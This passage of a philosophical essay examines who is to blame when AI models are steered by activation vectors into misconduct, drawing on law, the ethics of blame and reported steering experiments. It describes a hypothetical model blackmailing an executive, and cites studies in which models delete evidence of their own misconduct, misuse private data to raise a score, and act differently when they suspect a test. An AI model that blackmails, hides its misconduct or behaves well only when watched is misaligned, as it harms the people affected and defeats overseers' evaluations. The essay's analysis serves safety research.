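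With machines, philosophers more often worry that nobody will be responsible. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, sets out the argument for this "responsibility gap". The machine can't be responsible because it isn't a moral agent, and because it makes its own decisions, people may lack the control and foresight needed to be responsible for them. Sven Nyholm answers that a supervised machine and its human supervisor act together, so we should judge them much as we judge people who act together. Köhler doubts that current machines can act together with anyone. He thinks people simply use them as they use animals, and when someone sets a dog on a neighbour, we blame that person for the bite.

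Köhler's account fits a model that can't be responsible for anything. If a model could be responsible for what it does unsteered, using it would be more like using a person.

### What each person has to foresee

Suppose a researcher makes and publishes the "desperate" vector, and an engineer adds it to Alex. The model's developer lets customers add their own vectors, and a manager lets Alex send email without anyone reviewing it first. All four helped cause the threat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of responsibility also require that people acted freely and could have considered the possible consequences. The four differ mainly in what they could foresee.

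The researcher only supplied a means. Knowing that somebody could misuse the vector isn't enough for blame, since most research into what makes models dangerous could be misused. To be blameworthy, the researcher would have to know that a particular person meant to misuse it, or release it carelessly when the danger was high and there was little to gain. The legal scholar Sanford Kadish asks whether recklessly helping with somebody else's crime can ever justify convicting the helper. Whatever the law should do, we morally blame people for that kind of carelessness, such as leaving a loaded gun where a furious neighbour can reach it.

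The engineer is to blame if they know the vector could make the model do serious harm and use it without testing it properly, even if they neither want blackmail nor foresee it in particular. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measures how steering meant to change one behaviour affects others, across seven areas of safety, so engineers have fair warning about side effects. But what they can reasonably foresee changes over time. Before Anthropic reported that "peaceful" vectors made destructive acts more common in Claude Mythos Preview, an engineer who added one to make a coding assistant more pleasant would have found it hard to predict that the assistant might delete somebody's files. The encyclopedia has a similar example about a programmer who released an early computer worm that copied itself much faster than he expected. It is debatable whether he was negligent, because few people had any experience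 of worms then, but a programmer who released one today could not use that excuse.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) divides legal fault between developer and user. If the developer built sound safeguards and the user deliberately bypassed them, the user is mainly liable. If the developer knew that the safeguards failed in predictable conditions and an ordinary request triggered the harm, the developer is mainly liable. If both were careless, they share liability, and if no reasonable developer could have predicted the behaviour, neither is at fault. A developer who lets customers add steering vectors has given them a way to bypass any restraint the model learned in training, and can hardly call the result unforeseeable. Mukherjee and Chang also treat developers as knowing about any risk their own system has recorded. This would include a steered model's written reasoning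 that described its email as blackmail, although the developer would have little chance to act on that warning if the email went out a second later.

Others have made the manager's mistake of trusting an automated system too much. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Crews on two nearby ships had identified the plane correctly, but their captains didn't object because they thought the Vincennes had better information from its automated defence system. How much we should blame the manager depends on whether the manager had any reason to distrust Alex. If nobody mentioned the steering, the manager has a good excuse for not suspecting it, but not for letting an assistant send sensitive email unread.

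It is also possible that everyone was slightly careless and nobody could have foreseen the threat. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate tests, a badly designed interface and poor follow-up of earlier accidents, and according to the main analysis it was hard to blame any one person. If the blackmail happened like that, each of the four would be to blame for their own carelessness, but perhaps none of them for blackmail.

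### Acting through an innocent agent

Criminal law already has a way to deal with people who use somebody else to commit a crime. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency*, a guide for lawyers, describes an English case from 1840. A mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of poison, told her it was medicine and asked her to give it to the baby. The nurse didn't, but her five-year-old son found the bottle and gave the baby a fatal dose. The law treated the boy's act as the mother's, so she was guilty of murder. In *Innocent Agency and Causation*, Glanville Williams (1992) argues that the instigator in such a case is the perpetrator, not an accessory to the innocent agent's act.

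Mukherjee and Chang call an AI system the "quintessential" innocent agent, because it can commit the forbidden act but can't have a guilty mind. The comparison works well for an engineer who steers Alex to get the threat sent. Like the mother, the engineer intends the act but leaves it to something that doesn't share the guilt.

It works less well for the others. Under the Australian rule, the defendant must have the state of mind that the offence requires and must intentionally bring about the conduct, which excludes the careless researcher and the trusting manager. A prosecutor would also have to show that the engineer caused the threat, which could be difficult if the model sometimes resorts to blackmail without steering. The rule also applies to the conduct of "another person", and the law treats a model as property, so a court might see the model as more like the poison than the boy.

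The doctrine also can't help us decide whether steering excuses the model. Mukherjee and Chang's reason for calling a model innocent applies equally when nobody is steering it. According to the Australian guide, the prosecution doesn't have to prove that the agent was innocent, despite the doctrine's name, so a court could convict the engineer without reaching any view about the model.

### Can the engineer blame the model?

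Suppose the model is to blame for the threat, and the engineer who steered it publishes an angry essay about its lack of scruples. Something is wrong with this even if the essay is true. Philosophers say the engineer lacks the standing to blame the model.

In *Does God have the moral standing to blame?*, Todd starts from two retorts that G. A. Cohen identified. Someone who says "Look who's talking" accuses the critic of having done the same sort of thing. Someone who says "You're involved in it yourself" accuses the critic of being partly responsible for the act they are criticising. Neither speaker is denying that the act was wrong, and other people can still condemn it.

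In *Manipulation and Moral Standing* (2012), Todd had turned this into an argument against compatibilism. He took Mele's story of Diana and Ernie and put God in Diana's place. God plans the whole history of the world, including a murder that Ernie commits for selfish reasons. It seems absurd for God to blame him. Todd thinks the explanation compatibilists will want to give, that God lacks the standing to blame Ernie, fails because God is perfectly good and planned the murder only as part of the best possible world. He thinks the better explanation is that Ernie isn't responsible.

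King replies that if Ernie weren't responsible, nobody could properly blame him. But God's blame seems wrong in a special way, so the explanation should be something about God. If Charlie chose the restaurant, he can't very well scold Linus for ordering ice cream, even if there was nothing wrong with the choice, and King thinks God's involvement undermines God's blame in the same way. In *Resisting Todd's moral-standing zygote argument*, McKenna explains that the manipulator's blame is wrong because the manipulator intends the wrongdoing. *Theological Determinism and God's Standing to Blame*, by Capes, argues that God would have no standing to blame people for sins God had determined, even if they deserved blame.

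Todd denies that anyone can lose their standing to blame through blameless involvement. "You forced me to do it" works as a reply because the speaker is denying responsibility. "You asked me to do it" works only if it shows that the critic isn't committed to the values they appeal to. Todd concludes that if compatibilism is true, a God who is committed to those values could blame Ernie, and that people who find this unacceptable should give up compatibilism.

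On any of these views, an engineer who wanted the executive blackmailed can't condemn the model for doing it. The disagreement matters more when a developer steers a model in a safety test, hoping it will refuse, and then condemns it for complying. For King, the developer's involvement is a problem even if the test was entirely proper. McKenna's explanation doesn't apply, because the developer never intended any wrongdoing. Todd would ask only whether the developer sincerely opposes blackmail. King seems closest to the truth, because a developer who has searched for the steering strength at which a model complies is in a poor position to be indignant when it does, even if the developer's opposition to blackmail is sincere.

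King's reply also suggests a rough test of whether steering excuses a model. If blaming the model seems as wrong for the executive as for the engineer, the steering has probably excused it. If it seems wrong only for the engineer, the model may well be to blame, and the engineer is the wrong person to complain. Either way, a developer needs no standing to report what the model did, warn customers or retrain it.

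### Steering that the model agreed to

Sometimes an engineer's steering helps a model do something it was already going to do. Suppose Alex has decided on blackmail without any steering, but its draft of the threat is unclear, and an engineer who has read the draft adds a vector for clear writing. Buckareff said that helpers committed to Plum's goals would share responsibility for the murder, and would presumably say the same of this engineer. The model is as much to blame as it would have been for the unclear version. The engineer is an accomplice, and so has no standing to condemn the threat.

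A model might also ask for steering or agree to it. In the Australian guide's example, a passenger who keeps buying drinks for a driver helps the driver commit an offence, and both are guilty. If the passenger instead secretly adds alcohol to the driver's glass, the passenger has brought about the offence. Steering is like the first case if the model knowingly agreed to it, and like the second if nobody told the model.

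A model's agreement to being steered would count only if the model knew roughly what the vector might make it do and could refuse. It would also have to answer while nobody was steering it, since otherwise an engineer could add a vector for compliance and then ask permission. Even then, a yes might only show that the developer had trained the model to accept whatever the developer proposed.

A model might agree to be steered because it expected to notice the vector and resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, give a reason to doubt that noticing would help it resist. They trained seven models to report steering. The best one detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it had not been trained on, named 71.2% of the concepts correctly and raised no false alarms. Yet the trained models were consistently easier to steer than the originals, on both factual and safety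 tests.

Agreement also affects only what the model and the engineer can say to each other. The executive didn't agree to anything.

### What a steered misdeed is evidence of

A developer who steers a model into blackmail may have uncovered a tendency or created one. To tell which, we need to know how likely a better model would be to do the same under the same steering.

How strongly a steered misdeed counts as evidence about a model's character depends on what the steering changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model is unscrupulous, meaning that it does wrong when it thinks it can get away with it. Steering with a strong "desperate" vector produces blackmail in 90% of runs if the model is unscrupulous and in 75% if it isn't. Seeing one blackmail attempt then raises the probability that the model is unscrupulous from 10% to only 12%. Suppose the developer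 instead suppresses the model's suspicion that it is being tested, after which an unscrupulous model does wrong in 40% of runs and a scrupulous one in 2%. Seeing one misdeed then raises the probability from 10% to 69%.

Steering of the second kind imitates ordinary use, where the model may have no reason to suspect a test. Anthropic tried it before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model never misbehaved, but in over 80% of the scenarios it remarked that this might be a test. The researchers then collected 14 vectors connected with testing, fiction and fakery, and steered the model away from them. Every vector they tried made the model mention tests less often. With some vectors the rate of misconduct rose to as much as 8%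 or 9%, though with most it was between zero and 5%. Steering against ten random features of the same size produced no misconduct, so disturbing the model wasn't enough to cause it. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without any steering.

Other scenarios gave weaker results. Misconduct rose from zero to a few percent when the model was tempted to sabotage research, and stayed at zero when it was tempted to commit financial crime. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. It adds that this needn't involve scheming, since suspecting a test might simply remind the model of its principles.

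I think this is real but fairly weak evidence about the unsteered model, because the steering may have removed more than the suspicion of being tested. In one run the model deleted incriminating files without any of the reasoning that usually comes with such behaviour. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have made it take every available action without much thought, or may have damaged its reasoning. One of the most effective features to suppress was for "fake or suspicious content". A person who could no longer find anything suspicious would stop suspecting tests, but would also be much easier to fool. In longer conversations, the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios rather than pursuing bad aims of its own, as we would expect if it were gullible. But gullibility doesn't easily explain one of those conversations, in which the model, with the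 same feature suppressed, wrote that using people's private data broke the rules and then used it anyway to get a better score.

Developers can get better evidence by checking whether the same internal state occurs alongside misconduct when nobody is steering the model. Anthropic did this with 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the features only weakly predicted misconduct.

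Another check is to steer a model whose ordinary behaviour is already known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model that researchers had trained to add a certain kind of label to its code only during evaluations. Steering made it behave during an evaluation as it did in ordinary use. The results were less encouraging in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), where a model produced a telltale marker more often when told it was being evaluated. Steering changed how often the marker appeared less than telling the model whether it was being evaluated did. A steered model may therefore behave well only because it is still responding as if it were being tested.

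Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that some models are more willing to go along with harmful requests if they think nothing real is at stake. Misconduct in an ordinary test could make those models look worse than they are.

Removing a restraint is different from removing a belief about the situation. If an engineer takes away a model's concern for other people and the model then blackmails someone, we learn that this concern had been holding it back, which is to the model's credit. Sally's murder shows that nothing else in her would have stopped her once the psychologists erased her kindness, though it doesn't show that she was secretly vicious before. A developer would want to know if a model also lacked any other restraint.

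Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how, in 2026, Anthropic also looked for signs that Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested without saying so, and studied the effect of suppressing that suspicion. Steering with the "peaceful" vector made the same model less likely to stop and think, which is closer to removing a restraint. But the researchers tested the vector on sessions that had already ended badly without steering, so the experiment could show what made an existing tendency stronger or weaker, but it didn't uncover that tendency.

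Steering is usually a poor excuse for a misdeed that is good evidence about the model. Suppose the steering only stopped Claude from suspecting a test, and Claude then deleted the files. Claude thought the situation was real, so the steering doesn't excuse it, just as a hidden police camera doesn't excuse a thief. But if almost any model would have done the same under the steering vector, we learn little about this one and have more reason to excuse it. Even the best evidence of a bad tendency is about what the model would do. A developer who finds that a model destroys evidence when it thinks nobody is checking has good reason to retrain it, but can't blame it for deletions it has never had the chance to make.
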